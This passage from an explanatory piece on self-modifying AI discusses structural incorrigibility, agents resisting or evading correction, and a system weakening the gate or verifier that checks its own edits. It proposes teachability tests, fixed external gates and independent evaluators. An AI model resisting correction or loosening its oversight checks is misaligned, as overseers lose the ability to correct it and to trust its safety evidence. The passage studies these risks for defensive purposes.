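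A system could also lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction. It might simplify its internal representations and drop a distinction that never affected its score, such as whether a customer agreed to have a delivery left with a neighbour. People could still correct individual cases, but the system may store those corrections as exceptions without learning the general rule.

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction because it foresees that adopting a new goal would make its current one less likely to be achieved. Wang and colleagues describe *structural incorrigibility*, in which a system becomes uncorrectable even though it never resists correction. This could happen to an agent with little foresight, so it may be the more pressing danger in the early systems where Goertzel expected goals to drift. Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent might deliberately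 make itself less teachable if corrections lower its expected utility.

The evidence for this is still modest. Researchers have found that deep neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn from new experience during long training, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Wang and colleagues cite this as a parallel, noting that it also affects networks that don't modify themselves. In their small synthetic study, visible competence hardly changed while corrections became less effective. They present the study as an illustration of the mechanism and don't claim to have observed the problem in deployed systems.

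One proposed safeguard is to measure teachability directly by giving the system a batch of corrections and testing how much it changes. The firm could correct a copy of the parcel planner on ten school deliveries, then check whether the copy also improves on other school deliveries. If the same ten corrections have less effect on each new version, the planner is becoming harder to teach, even if every version passes its ordinary tests. Another proposal is to reserve some of the system's capacity for future corrections and prevent ordinary optimization from using it up.

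### Verifiers that approve their own replacements

A system that can rewrite its top level may also be able to rewrite whatever enforces these safeguards. Wang and colleagues (2025) state that the Two-Gate guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the limit on flexibility. Otherwise, the system may have an incentive to weaken the gate, because a weaker gate accepts more edits that raise the system's utility. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or adding a second gate to check changes to the first. The second gate would need the same protection, and they don't claim to have solved that problem.

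A verifier can get worse through a series of approvals that each seem reasonable. Suppose the parcel firm's verifier wrongly accepts 5% of harmful changes, and it is allowed to replace itself with a faster verifier if the two give nearly the same verdicts on recent cases. Harmful changes are rare, so a replacement that wrongly accepts 1.2 times as many of them as its predecessor will usually pass this test. After ten such replacements, the verifier wrongly accepts about 31% of harmful changes.

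Testing the newest verifier and the first one on a stored set of harmful changes that the system can't edit would reveal whether the verifier has become more lenient. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues want an independent evaluator to judge changes to a robot's verification stage. They also point out that some physical failures are irreversible, so finding out later that the verifier was too lenient may not be enough. The evaluator is also less independent than it looks if the system can influence the people who maintain it, or their data.

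### Safety evidence that expires

A safety test provides evidence about the version tested. If a full evaluation takes two weeks and the system rewrites itself every night, the results describe a version that is fourteen revisions old. Evaluators can at least rely on the goal and selection rule being the same if only the lower layers have changed, but if the top level can change too, they have to check whether the rules that made the old evidence relevant still apply.

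Testing every possible future version in advance is infeasible. If the system can choose among ten edits each night, there are 10^30 possible sequences in a month. Wang and colleagues' definition of teachability covers *all* permitted sequences, so showing that a system is teachable would require a proof about what the edits can do, or tight restrictions on which edits the system may make. A more practical policy is to treat safety evidence as still valid after only certain kinds of change. The firm might accept a new stop-ordering module after a short test, but repeat the full evaluation whenever the system alters its score, its verifier or the way it learns from corrections.

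The more safety real agents lose as they revise themselves, the faster the evidence becomes outdated. Chen and colleagues say the most neglected part of the field is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. To isolate the effect of a rewritable top level, researchers could start two copies of the same agent, let one rewrite everything and the other only its lower layers, and give both the same tasks and computing budget. After every ten revisions, they would give both copies the same hidden safety tests and the same batch of corrections. If both copies got worse at the same rate, the decline would probably come from the lower layers, and freezing the top level would not prevent it.
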